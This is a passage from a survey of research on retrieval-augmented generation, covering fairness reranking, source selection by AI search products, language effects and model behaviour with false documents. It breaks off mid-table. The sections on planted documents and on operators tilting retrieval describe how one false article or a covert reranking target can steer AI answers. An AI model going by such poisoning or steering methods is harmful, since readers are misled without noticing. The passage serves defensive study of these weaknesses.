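Suppose there are 200 questions in the invented system and μ is 20. At the first position, a group 1 document loses 0.03 and a group 2 document gains 0.03. If only that position is being filled, FARO chooses the group 2 document unless its relevance is more than 0.06 lower. At the third position the margin is 0.02, so FARO gives up more relevance at positions where a document has more influence.

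The next table shows the results measured with three documents. Relevance is 1 if the system keeps the three most relevant candidates and 0 if it keeps the three least relevant.

| Test and model | Bias, ordinary retrieval | Bias, FARO | Relevance, FARO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, Llama | −0.24 | −0.06 | 0.995 |
| Politics, Gemma | −0.18 | −0.14 | 1.000 |
| Politics, Mistral | −0.36 | 0.04 | 0.910 |
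| Politics, Qwen | −0.47 | 0.05 | 0.809 |
| Gender, Llama | −0.76 | −0.08 | 0.932 |
| Gender, Gemma | −0.47 | −0.10 | 0.848 |
| Gender, Mistral | −0.62 | −0.04 | 0.852 |
| Gender, Qwen | −0.65 | −0.08 | 0.836 |

Across all document counts, measured bias met the limit in 8 of 12 political settings and 9 of 12 gender settings. Gemma's political answers never met it. Qwen's political bias overshot with two documents, going from −0.38 to 0.14, and three of the four models missed the limit on gender with five documents. The gender corrections generally reduced relevance more because the store held far fewer women, so FARO had to select from further down the list to include them.

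As in the tests by Hu and colleagues, refusals count as unbiased, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a system could get a perfect score by refusing every question. Without documents, Mistral refused all 220 gender questions and so received a gender bias score of zero. Gemma's gender score appeared to improve from −0.67 with one document to −0.42 with five, but its refusals rose from 14.5% to 53.6%. Among the questions it answered, the bias grew from about −0.79 to −0.90. The published results give no refusal rates for FARO, so some of Gemma's improvement with FARO could also be due to more refusals.

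FARO also needs a group label on every candidate document, and enough relevant documents from each group. For gender, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues compared the labels in a database of famous people with those in Wikidata and discarded the mismatches, which left more than 70,000 biographies (*A Dataset Generation Method for Bias Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). The political statements came with labels, but company files and web pages usually don't, and labelling them is hard. When Kim and colleagues asked three people to mark political documents as left, centre or right, pairs agreed only 64% of the time on average. The researchers' labelling model agreed with the people 60% of the time.

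### When should answers be split equally?

Both groups of researchers treat a score of zero as the goal. This makes sense when either answer is correct. For example, one question in the FARO tests is "Who is a person whose work as a PHILOSOPHER had impact?", with Plato and Susanne Langer as the options. A system that nearly always picks the man for such questions has a preference that the questions do not justify. Zhao and colleagues state that equal frequencies suit their questions because of how they designed them, and are not a general requirement.

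Even here, choosing zero as the target is a value judgment. The store has biographies of 89 female and 1,143 male philosophers. A system that named philosophers in those proportions would match its source but score −0.86, close to the worst possible result. However, the source reflects whom the public has paid attention to, which is a reason not to treat its proportions as correct. Zhao and colleagues left out sports, where they considered the real distribution too skewed, and occupations with fewer than five people of either gender. An operator who adopts the same target for other subjects would have to make similar decisions.

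Equal treatment produces errors when the facts differ between groups. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, give the example of the US draft, which applies only to men. They also report that Claude wrongly described military fitness requirements as the same for men and women. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 rewarded models for ignoring differences between groups. They separate tests of fact from tests of values, and criticise a third type that doesn't specify whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. The philosopher question arguably belongs to this third type.

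Political questions are harder still, because many mix facts with values. One FARO question is about the effects of animal agriculture. One option describes meat as a personal choice and stresses farming's role in rural economies, while the other points to environmental damage and recommends plant-based diets. These options do not contradict each other on the facts, and the evidence for a factual claim is no weaker because one political side makes the claim more often. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a large study of how people rate AI answers, found that people's reasons for disliking an answer included both one-sidedness and false balance, which means presenting both sides as equally right despite unequal evidence.

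A system can also score zero over many questions while giving a one-sided answer to each. For example, it would score zero if it always took the liberal side on 100 economic questions and the conservative side on 100 social ones. In *ReFaRAG*, Zhao and colleagues concede that counting answers works poorly for ambiguous questions and for those on which reasonable values differ.

### Should an operator tilt retrieval on purpose?

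One argument for tilting the retriever is that an unadjusted retriever with a liberal or male lean passes part of that lean on to the reader. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues more generally that every system takes some position on political topics, even through inaction, and that developers can only approximate neutrality. Adjusting a small retriever also takes much less compute than retraining a large model.

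A given tilt suits only one generator. By the rough estimate above, an operator who tuned a retriever for Llama 8B and then switched to Llama 405B would move the political answers from balance to about 0.36 in favour of conservatives. More seriously, the same method works for any target. An operator who can move a score from −0.47 to zero can often move it well past zero, and readers who see only the selected documents are unlikely to notice. Tilting also withholds some of the most relevant documents from the reader, which is hard to defend when the question has a correct answer.

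Some methods try to reduce bias without deliberately introducing an opposite bias. *Fair RAG* (2026) reranks documents towards a chosen mix of groups, then slightly adjusts the generator's output probabilities to offset the documents' remaining skew. In classifying people's occupations, it had the lowest disparity of the methods compared. Another method is to rewrite the user's question before the search, which *Masking or Mitigating?* (2026) found reduced retriever bias overall. The paper did not test whether the answers improved, and a generator could weaken or amplify the effect.

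For contested questions, a fixed mix of viewpoints seems easier to justify. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) first skewed the document store by adding true but one-sided documents on 210 controversial questions. They then gave the generator two supporting documents, two opposing and one neutral, with an instruction to avoid bias. On a scale from −1 to 1, the full method moved answers 0.11 to 0.35 closer to zero, and in the main experiment the remaining tilt was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They excluded refusals from the score so that the system could not improve its result by declining to answer.

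If the linear formula applied here, balanced documents would leave the model's intercept in place. The instruction may have reduced it, and so may the option of a neutral answer, which the two-option political tests did not allow. The method also balances the documents for each question separately, so one-sided answers on different subjects cannot cancel out. But it relies on a classifier to identify which side each document takes, and it can't supply an opposing view missing from the store.

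## Whose sources and accounts do AI search products favour?

AI search products draw on noticeably different sources, even for identical questions. Most of the products tested give extra weight to Wikipedia. The language of a question also affects which sources a product uses and, on disputed subjects, sometimes the answer itself. The operator of a private document store can add a missing viewpoint, but users of an AI search product depend on what it selects from the open web.

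An AI search product retrieves some pages, cites some of them, and uses some of the cited text in its answer. A cited forum thread can contribute almost nothing to that answer. Outsiders can usually see only the citations and the answer, so most audits start there.

### Five systems, the same questions

For *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) sent 11,000 real Google queries, 1,000 on each of 11 topics, to five systems. These were GPT-4o-mini without web search, the same model with web search, Perplexity's search running a Grok model, Google AI Overviews and ordinary Google Search. The table covers the four that give sources.

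| | GPT-4o-mini with search | AI Overviews | Perplexity with Grok | Google Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries with at least one source | 97% | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Queries citing Wikipedia | 49% | 28% | 58% | 81% |
| Citations to encyclopedias and reference sites | 27.3% | 10.3% | 13.1% | 11.0% |
| Citations to news media | 7.2% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Citations to social media and forums | 0.1% | 8.5% | 0.0% | 13.4% |

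Wikipedia was the most cited site in every system. The figure for AI Overviews is probably low partly because many queries produced no overview. The systems differed most on social media and forums, which Google's two services cited regularly and the other two almost never cited.

The researchers also compared the 100 sites that each system cited most, dividing the number of sites on both lists by the number on at least one. GPT-4o-mini with search overlapped 24% with AI Overviews and 25% with Google Search, while Google's two services overlapped 68% with each other. Two lists of 100 with a 25% overlap share 40 sites, so the lists differ less than the percentage suggests.

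The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, through OpenAI's programming interface, so these results do not describe ChatGPT as it is now. The queries date from about 2018, and the Google searches all used one location in Illinois.

### From citation to answer

To study the third step, Huang and colleagues used 1,100 queries per system. A language model split each answer into single factual statements. The researchers cut every cited page into passages of about 100 words, and another model estimated the probability that each passage implied each statement. For each statement, they kept the highest probability from any of the page's passages, then averaged these values over the statements to get the page's coverage, pₖ.

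Their first measure, Equal Coverage, shows how unevenly an answer's K cited pages support it:

EC = (1/K) Σ | pₖ − p̄ |

Here p̄ is the average coverage of those pages. If three pages score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the average is 0.5 and EC is 0.2. An EC of zero would mean that all three support the answer equally. The second measure, Coverage Parity, is calculated over many answers. It takes the average of pₖ − p̄ for each kind of source, such as government sites, and then averages the sizes of these gaps. Zero means that no kind of source is systematically over- or under-used.

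Wikipedia pages scored 2.6 percentage points above the average for their answers in GPT-4o-mini with search, 5.4 points above in AI Overviews and 9.6 points above in Perplexity. Social media and forum pages cited in AI Overviews scored 22.1 points below average. Pages with a negative tone scored 13.8 points below average in AI Overviews and 10.1 points below in Perplexity. AI Overviews also appeared to use sources less evenly than GPT-4o-mini (0.177 against 0.164), but the difference was not significant on the 338 queries where the researchers could score both.

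pₖ measures how much of the answer a page supports, which can differ from how much of the page the model used. A page that agrees with the answer scores well even if the model took the facts from elsewhere. The scoring also favours long pages, which have more passages that might match. Pages under 200 words scored 13 to 18 points below average, but in a smaller sample this gap almost disappeared when the researchers averaged over passages instead of taking the best one. Wikipedia articles tend to be long and forum posts short, so the scoring method may explain part of the differences in their scores. The model may also sometimes have been right to ignore a forum post.

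### Fewer signs of doubt

Answers also contained less hedging when the model could search. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of GPT-4o-mini's text without search and 1.5% with it. The share was 2.2% in Perplexity and 1.0% in Google's AI Overviews, but Google's product runs on a different model, so search may not be the only cause of its lower share.

Words of certainty such as "always" also became rarer, but by less than tentative words, so the ratio of certain to tentative words rose from 0.39 without search to 0.49 in both GPT-4o-mini with search and AI Overviews. Huang and colleagues argue that the answers may sound more certain than their sources warrant. However, they compared the answers with those of a model without search, and did not measure whether the answers hedged less than their sources. Some reduction in hedging is reasonable when a model has retrieved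 the answer. The loss of hedging matters more when the sources are tentative or disagree.

### Company platforms and similar answers

Some AI search products often cite their own company's sites. Zha and Chang (2026), in *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, collected 1,920 responses to health queries across 12 countries. In the United States, AI Overviews cited YouTube, which Google's parent company owns, more than any other site, including the Mayo Clinic. On Baidu, China's leading search engine, an independent medical site came first, followed by several of Baidu's own services. Ownership may not explain YouTube's position, since Perplexity also cited it for 38% of queries in the tests by Huang and colleagues. Readers can learn little about a source's authority from the name "YouTube", because the most cited channels included both hospitals and The Infographics Show, a general-interest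 channel.

*Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested both search engines with 500 everyday queries in English and Chinese. Baidu's Chinese overviews took 27% of their source listings from a single site, compared with 7% for Google's. Google's English and Chinese overviews listed 5,341 sites in total, but only 179 appeared in both languages. The answers were still similar in meaning, with median scores between 0.70 and 0.81 on an embedding-based scale where 1 is the maximum. For everyday questions, the choice of sources may therefore affect which publishers people see more than what they learn. On disputed questions, however, the whole answer may depend on one fact, and two answers can score as similar even if they contradict each other on it.

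### English or the language of the question?

Retrievers tend to favour passages in English and in the language of the question. Park and Lee (2025), in *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems*, retrieved Wikipedia passages, translated those in other languages into a target language, and measured how far the translated passages rose in the ranking, as a percentage of the maximum possible rise. For Portuguese questions, the score was 39 for translation into Portuguese and 47 for translation into English. For English questions, it was 56 for translation into English and 33 to 37 for translation into seven other languages. The questions came from a collection built mainly around English Wikipedia, which may have raised the scores for English. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) found the same advantage for English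 before adjusting the measure.

A document's language also affects whether a model cites it. Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, gave six models English questions, relevant documents and statements that needed a citation. They then translated only the document that the model should cite. Llama 3.3 70B chose the right document 86% of the time when it was in English, 76% in Spanish and 67% in Swahili. Averaged over the six models, accuracy fell by 8 percentage points for Spanish and 24 for Swahili. Some of this drop may come from weaker comprehension rather than a preference for English, but either way the models cite the translated documents less often.

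In another test, the models chose between one relevant document and one irrelevant one. They made more mistakes when only the irrelevant document was in English than when both were. With non-English questions, the models often favoured documents in the question's language over English ones. In 28 of 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy was highest when the relevant document was in the question's language and the rest were in English.

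### Disputed history and territory

The language of a question can change a model's account of history even without retrieval. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked 11 models in 12 languages about disputed inventions. The models named Alexander Popov as a claimant to the invention of radio in 85% of answers in Russian and about half of answers in other languages. They named Marconi in almost every answer in all 12 languages.

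With retrieval, answers can also reflect differences between source documents, and Wikipedia's language editions can differ a great deal. Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026), in *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, examined 119 citations in the Romanian, Hungarian and English articles on a 1330 battle between Hungary and Wallachia, now part of Romania. Only two sources appeared in more than one edition. In the Romanian article, 91% of citations supported the Romanian account, while the Hungarian article was roughly balanced. Xia and Gomez-Zara (2026), in *Framing War Across Languages*, compared accounts of 158 wars in 20 editions. The accounts diverged when the editions' own communities were involved in a war, but were otherwise similar.

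Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, tested how retrieved documents affect answers about 251 disputed territories. GPT-4o-mini's answers on Crimea favoured Russia when it had no documents, but favoured Ukraine when it received documents, most of which supported Ukraine's claim. On the Spratly Islands, GPT-4o without documents answered "China" in Chinese and "Vietnam" in English and Vietnamese. When it received only English documents, its Chinese answers changed to "Vietnam".

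When the researchers asked GPT-4o for citations, it used the same neutral English document to support Vietnam's claim in Vietnamese and China's claim in Chinese. A product could therefore show every reader the same source and still give speakers of different languages opposite accounts of it.

### Local sources and regions

Searching in a national language increases the share of local sources. When Zha and Chang asked their health questions in English from South Korea, 2.7% of the sources in AI Overviews were Korean, compared with 36.4% when they asked in Korean. In Japan, the share rose from 16.6% to 57.5%. This doesn't help people who normally search in English. For English queries, local sources made up 48.2% of citations in Australia, 2.3% in India and 0.2% in Nigeria. These figures include only sites with national web addresses, so they leave out local organisations whose addresses end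 in .com.

*Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared the news sources that four language models with web search and three search engines returned for 1,901 events in nine countries. For people asking in their own language from their own country, 41.3% of the search engines' sources were domestic. The models' shares were 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. GPT-4o-mini had the smallest gap, and the difference between it and Google alone was not statistically significant. All four models are old by current standards.

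Domestic outlets were already a minority in the search engines' results, and their share was generally higher in countries with more registered websites. The problem therefore depends partly on how much local material is online and easy to find. The models were less consistent in how many outlets they used. For questions in the local language, GPT-4o-mini and Perplexity used fewer than the search engines, but Grok used more.

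Rerankers do not seem to worsen or correct the regional imbalance. In *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?*, Samuel, Van Durme and Yang (2026) tested six rerankers on English Wikipedia articles. They measured how closely the visibility of different groups in the top ten results matched a target distribution, with 1 being a perfect match. Overall scores stayed between 0.33 and 0.35 before and after reranking, even when relevance improved sharply. In a separate test, one reranker filled its top ten with relevant articles and scored 0.96 for the range of languages but only 0.83 for the regions the articles were about. One likely reason is that the text often doesn't state a region.

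### What would a fair selection be?

These studies use four different standards of fairness. The first is reliability, which could justify ignoring forums and relying on hospitals or encyclopedias. The others are balance between viewpoints, a reasonable share of visibility for publishers or groups, and service to the user's own community through sources in their language or country.

Samuel and colleagues use an exposure standard that gives equal weight to each group's share of the relevant articles and its share of the world's population. Different weights would give different scores. Exposure can also conflict with usefulness. For a query about the basics of sailing and types of sailboat, seven of the ten keyword search results were about American subjects. The researchers' more geographically varied ranking included several articles about individual people, which would be of little use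 to someone who wanted an overview.

*MLAIRE* (2026) defends favouring results in the user's language because people prefer results they can read easily. It also found that models answered non-English questions less accurately when given an English passage than when given an equivalent passage in the question's language. Kerche and colleagues want a mix of local and international sources, partly because outlets that AI search products overlook may lose visitors and income.

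How an AI search product should weigh sources probably depends on the question. A Nigerian asking about malaria treatment needs both reliable medical information and to know which drugs local clinics stock, so local sources deserve more weight. On the question of who owns Crimea, giving readers their own community's account would reinforce the dispute. Balance matters more there, though the product should still report legal and historical facts accurately.

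### Remedies

The best evidence for retrieving documents in several languages comes from questions about disputed territories. Li, Luo and colleagues measured how much a model's choice of claimant depended on the language of the question. Command-R scored 28.7 without retrieval, 12.2 with documents in the question's language, and 5.9 when the system also searched in English and the languages of the other claimants. Its answers in different languages also agreed more often. But agreement was highest when the model received only English documents for questions in every language, so agreement can also result from one account displacing the others.

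Other remedies change how the documents reach the model. *Not All Languages are Equal* (2024) recommends including more non-English documents and not putting the English ones first, after finding that the position of the English documents affected how much the model favoured English. Park and Lee translate the retrieved passages into the question's language and add versions rewritten with the model's own knowledge. They report better answers and less language preference, although the rewriting could also introduce the model's own bias. A reranker could promote a wider range of sources, but it would need a chosen target and group labels, as FARO did, and could make the results somewhat less relevant.

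A product can also show readers that sources disagree. Creanga and colleagues gave a model conflicting Romanian and Turkish claims about a night attack in 1462 and tried four prompts. Another language model instance scored the summaries for neutrality from 0 to 1. A plain request for a summary scored 0.47, often because the model chose one side's version. Asking it to write as an academic historian raised the score to 0.97, and telling it to preserve the conflict and attribute each claim raised it to 1.00. The test covered only one event, and the last prompt asked for almost exactly what the scoring rewarded. The researchers also distinguish disputes over interpretation from disputes over fact. If one source gives 15,000 casualties and another 1,500, the answer should report both figures without implying that they are equally credible.

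## What does a model do when the documents it retrieves are false?

A language model that receives a false document often repeats the falsehood, even on questions it answers correctly without a document. Adding a true document alongside the false one helps a lot in some tests and very little in others. Several remedies reduce the errors, but they either lose some correct answers or need much more computing.

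### Two kinds of conflict

A retrieved document can contradict what the model learned in training. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, asked GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for treating agitation. Their medical reference gives 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document and 30 mg with the correct page. When the researchers changed the page to 45 mg, the model answered 45 mg. When they changed it to 300 mg, the model went back to 20 mg. Following the page corrected the model's original error but also led it to repeat a false figure, and it rejected the page's figure only when that figure was implausible.

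Retrieved documents can also contradict each other, and a system has to work out why before it can decide how to answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a search for Michael Jordan's year of birth that returns 1963, 1956 and 1998. The basketball player was born in 1963 and a professor of the same name in 1956, while 1998 is false. A good answer gives both true years, explains whose they are and leaves out 1998. The two parental-leave policies conflict because one replaced the other, so the answer there should give only the newer figure.

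### One false document

*ClashEval* contains 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. The researchers altered the answer in a relevant page, with changes ranging from slight to absurd, and gave six models one page at a time. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Own answer right, page false: followed the page | Own answer right, page false: kept its answer | Own answer wrong, page right: followed the page |
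|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 59% | 90% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 39% | 86% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 21% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 33% | 90% |

Models followed a page less often when its answer was further from their own, and when they had given their own answer a high probability. GPT-4 also followed pages less often when prompted to use its own judgement than when prompted to rely strictly on the page, so some of the errors come from models following instructions.

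The style of a false document also matters. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, had a language model write more than 10 million texts, including false ones in six styles. Texts written like encyclopedia entries or scientific references misled models most on questions that need a single fact, while news reports and confidently worded texts were more misleading on questions that need several steps of reasoning. When given a single false text, every model tested kept its own correct answer less than 20% of the time.

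That is a much lower rate than in *ClashEval*, and the quality of the false text probably explains part of the gap. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) traces a similar disagreement between two older studies to the same cause. One study swapped a name in an existing passage, and models kept their own answer 47% of the time. The other used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models followed the passage 96% of the time.

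Newer models are still vulnerable to well-written falsehoods. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They generated false documents for questions in health, psychology and economics, and kept only the 86 questions that every model had answered correctly at least 80% of the time. In a multiple-choice test, the models usually chose the false document's answer, although GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 did so less often than the others. On FaithEval, an older benchmark with more obviously false claims, the models mostly kept their own answers. Tests that use obvious falsehoods may therefore make current models look safer than they are.

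### Why no simple rule works

A model could always follow the documents it retrieves, or it could ignore them whenever they contradict its own answer. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o answered 47% of questions correctly without a document and 94% with a correct one. On recent news, the figures were 9% and 97%. Suppose that 95 of every 100 retrieved documents are correct and the model reads them perfectly. Following every document gives 95 right answers, compared with 47 for the model alone, but the model also repeats all five falsehoods, including about two that it would have avoided by itself. Ignoring the documents that contradict it would keep those two answers right but lose about 50 others.

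A more refined rule is to follow the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability. Wu, Wu and Zou generated one answer with the page and another without it, then calculated the average probability of the words in each. Answers generated with a page tend to have high probabilities whether or not they are right, so the researchers ranked each answer among others generated the same way and compared the percentiles. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. Errors from following a false page fell from 30.4% to 10.7% of answers, while errors from ignoring a correct page rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. For Llama 3, errors from ignoring a correct page rose from 2.1% to 18.8%.

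The benchmark contains far more false pages than an ordinary search would return. In a well-maintained document collection, the method would prevent fewer errors and overrule more accurate pages, so it could make answers worse overall. It is also likely to fail when facts have changed since the model was trained, which is when retrieval is most useful. For example, a model can be very confident about who was president when its training ended, and it will remain just as confident after someone else takes office.

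### When true and false documents arrive together

Most systems retrieve several documents, so a false one usually appears alongside others. In *Toward Robust RALMs*, Park and Lee (2024) took questions that models had answered correctly from five Wikipedia passages and added one false passage. On a standard set of questions, GPT-4o mini kept its correct answer 75% of the time and switched to the false one 16% of the time. For Gemma 7B, the figures were 58% and 33%. When told to reply "conflict" if the passages disagreed, GPT-4o mini did so in only 12% of the cases where they did.

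What a model learned in training can determine which of two conflicting documents it follows. In *ConflictBank* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), twelve models mostly dropped their original answer when they were given only a false document, but usually kept it when they were also given a document that supported it. This tendency helps when the original answer is right, but when that answer is out of date, it would also lead the model to follow an outdated document over a newer one.

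*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared false documents with true ones that answer a slightly different question. For example, a question might ask for California's minimum wage in 2015, and the true document might give the figure for 2016. The researchers wrote a matching false document that gave the 2016 figure as the wage for 2015. They tested six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on questions that each model could answer without documents.

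| Documents in the model's input | Chose the wrong answer they supported |
|---|---|
| True but about another time, place or thing | 29.3% |
| False | 75.4% |
| Correct document and true but off-target one | 0.9% |
| Correct document first, then the false one | 3.9% |
| False document first, then the correct one | 38.1% |

In *MisleadQA*, a correct document almost eliminated the harm from off-target facts, but a false document that came first still misled the models in more than a third of cases. Su and colleagues found the opposite order effect in *ConflictBank*, where larger models favoured the later document. The two results may be compatible, because *MisleadQA* put the documents after the question and *ConflictBank* put them before it, so the favoured document was nearest the question in both tests. If position is the cause, a system that puts its highest-ranked document next to the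 question gives that document extra influence, whether or not it is true.

Accurate documents that address a different question can also mislead systems that run their own searches. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added factual documents about closely related questions to the collections that search agents used. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and by 17.3 points in the worst case.

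### Planted documents

Someone who can publish where a system searches can steer its answers with very few documents. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) measured the effect of a single false article. They built four invented worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and wrote 587 questions about them. Because the people and events were fictional, the models had to rely on what they retrieved. In half the runs, they placed one false article at the top of the first search results. The models could search again and read any number of other articles.

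| Model | Accuracy, ordinary search | Accuracy, one false article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The six models tested, all now old, seldom checked further. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 searches and page reads per question in ordinary runs and 6.61 with the false article. The models remained highly confident in their wrong answers. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. That comparison used a small sample from one world, but it shows that the other articles contained enough information to answer the questions.

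The experiment tested only the top position, so it cannot show how much of the damage came from rank. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), a study of agents that write long reports, found that rank had little influence. The agents were affected more by whether the misleading document appeared to come from an authoritative institution, how it was written and when they encountered it.

The evidence is also mixed on whether more false documents do more harm. Wang, Prasad and colleagues took 200 questions with two correct answers, each supported by one document, and added one to three documents that all gave the same false answer. The score of a model that read everything at once fell by 46%. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* found that extra misleading documents did not consistently increase false conclusions. The difference could be because an agent chooses what to read and may never open the extra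 copies. Counting sources is a weak defence in either case, because research agents can treat paraphrased copies of one false claim as independent confirmation (*EchoSpec*, 2026).

### Weighting sources by credibility

A system can try to keep false documents out of the model's input by ranking trusted sources higher. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) retrieves three times as many documents as it needs, then multiplies each one's similarity to the question by a fixed weight for its type of source:

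score = similarity × weight

For health questions, the weights include 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs and 0.35 for unknown sources. The example below applies these weights to three documents with invented similarity scores.

| Document | Similarity | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog with a false claim | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
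| News report of this year's new guidance | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Government page with last year's guidance | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

The weights move the blog from first place to last. They also rank the outdated government page above the report that corrects it, because a source's type doesn't show whether a particular page is current. The weight for unknown sources could lower the ranking of accurate local sites that the system's builders have never classified. The paper presents the weights as assumptions and does not claim they are the best ones.

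Another option is to learn how much weight to give each source. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) raises a source's score when it contributes to answers that users confirm as correct, and lowers it after errors. This can separate a careful blog from a careless one. But it depends on users recognising wrong answers, which someone asking for a drug dose often can't do.

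### Answering from each document separately

A model that reads all its documents at once can overlook an answer that appears in only one of them. MADAM-RAG, the method proposed by Wang, Prasad and colleagues, gives every document its own reader:

1. For each document, a separate copy of the model answers the question from that document alone.
2. Another copy, the aggregator, compares these answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation.
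3. Each reader receives the aggregator's text and either keeps or revises its answer.
4. The process stops when no reader changes its answer, or after three rounds. The aggregator's latest answer is final.

In the Michael Jordan example, the readers' answers of 1963 and 1956 can both stand once the aggregator has identified them as concerning different people. But 1998 comes from a document about the same basketball player as 1963, so those two dates can't both be right. If only one document supports each date, the readers' discussion alone can't establish which is false. The model presumably has to use its parametric knowledge or detect something suspicious in the text.

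The researchers tested the method on FaithEval questions with conflicting documents and on RAMDocs, their own benchmark of 500 ambiguous questions. A typical RAMDocs question has two valid answers and five or six documents, one or two of which are false or irrelevant. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one.

| Benchmark and model | No documents | All documents at once | MADAM-RAG |
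|---|---|---|---|
| FaithEval, Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7% | 27.3% | 43.1% |
| FaithEval, Qwen2.5 72B | 26.4% | 38.5% | 57.7% |
| FaithEval, GPT-4o mini | 31.0% | 21.0% | 38.5% |
| RAMDocs, Llama 3.3 70B | 5.8% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| RAMDocs, Qwen2.5 72B | 4.2% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| RAMDocs, GPT-4o mini | 2.5% | 25.0% | 28.0% |

MADAM-RAG added 16 to 19 points on FaithEval but only 2 to 6 on RAMDocs, where a system has to keep some disagreements and reject others. Its score also fell as the researchers added more false documents, though it stayed ahead of the other methods. With five documents and three rounds, it calls the model up to 18 times instead of once. That many calls may be acceptable for a medical question but are hard to justify for every web search.

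Peng and colleagues also use comparison, but with fewer resources. They found that models distinguish true from false more reliably when they see two conflicting texts than when they judge one alone. Their method identifies the main subject of a suspect text, fetches a description of it from Wikipedia, and has the model write its own account from that description. The model then judges which of the two texts is more likely to be misinformation. With this method, Llama 3 8B detected 71% of simple factual falsehoods, up from 18%. The score counts only false texts, so it does not show how often the method would reject a true one. The method also depends on Wikipedia covering the subject correctly.

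### Reporting the conflict

A model can flag a conflict between its sources, or between a document and what it learned in training, instead of silently choosing a side. For the altered olanzapine page, a useful answer would be: "This page gives 45 mg, but the maximum I know of is lower. Check the official prescribing information." This answer would help even though GPT-4o's own figure of 20 mg was also wrong.

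Current models don't reliably point out conflicting information in their prompts. In the multiple-choice test by Luo and colleagues, only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict, although every prompt contained one. GPT-5.4 mentioned it most often. Gemini and the two open models noted it considerably more often in their reasoning than in the explanation meant for the user. Models that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the correct answer, but Gemini and Qwen sometimes pointed it out and followed the false document anyway.

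The researchers also set realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet from a false document. GPT-5.4 usually did the task, and it corrected the false claim more often than the other models did. Sonnet 5 refused more of the high-stakes tasks but was less likely to mention the conflict when it complied. Across the five models, detection fell from nearly every case for the least plausible documents to about a quarter for the most plausible, which readers are also least likely to catch. The researchers gave the models no standing instructions about conflicts, so a product that includes such instructions might get better results.

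Reporting a conflict also leaves the reader to settle it. An answer that presented 30 mg and 300 mg as two views on the dose would be worse than one that dismissed the second figure. The models also occasionally reported a conflict when the document was correct, and frequent false alarms could lead people to ignore the warnings.

### Declining to answer

A system can also refuse to answer when its documents are missing, off-target or contradictory. Wang, Chu and colleagues told their six models to answer only from documents that apply to the question, and otherwise to choose "insufficient information". When the models saw only an off-target document, they gave the kind of wrong answer it suggested 15% of the time, down from 29%. But correct answers fell from 57% to 7%, because the models stopped using what they had learned in training. Even when they saw only the correct document, their accuracy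 fell from 99% to 91%.

Models are also bad at deciding when to refuse. Park and Lee told models to reply "unanswerable" if the answer was not in the retrieved passages. When none of the passages contained the answer, GPT-4o mini refused 44% of the time, answered wrongly 54% of the time and answered correctly 2% of the time. Gemma 7B refused 52% of the time, but it also refused 29% of the questions that the passages did answer.

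Telling a model to rely on the retrieved documents gives almost no protection when the only relevant document is false. In *MisleadQA*, models repeated the falsehood 69% of the time with this instruction, compared with 75% without it. An organisation that gives the instruction, which the DSK suggests doing, therefore depends even more on the accuracy of its document store.

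## How often do AI search products mislead their users?

Audits from 2026 give very different error rates for AI search products, largely because they count different things as errors. On trending searches, about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the cited pages. On medical questions where doctors had named a specific error to avoid, 22% of overviews made such an error. Chatbots that search the web rejected most foreign propaganda but often cited partisan websites posing as local news.

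### Four kinds of failure

An answer can state something false, cite a page that doesn't support its claim, rely on a poor source, or leave out a warning. Any of these could mislead a parent who asks whether to call a doctor after a child bumps their head.

| Failure | Example | What an auditor needs to detect it |
|---|---|---|
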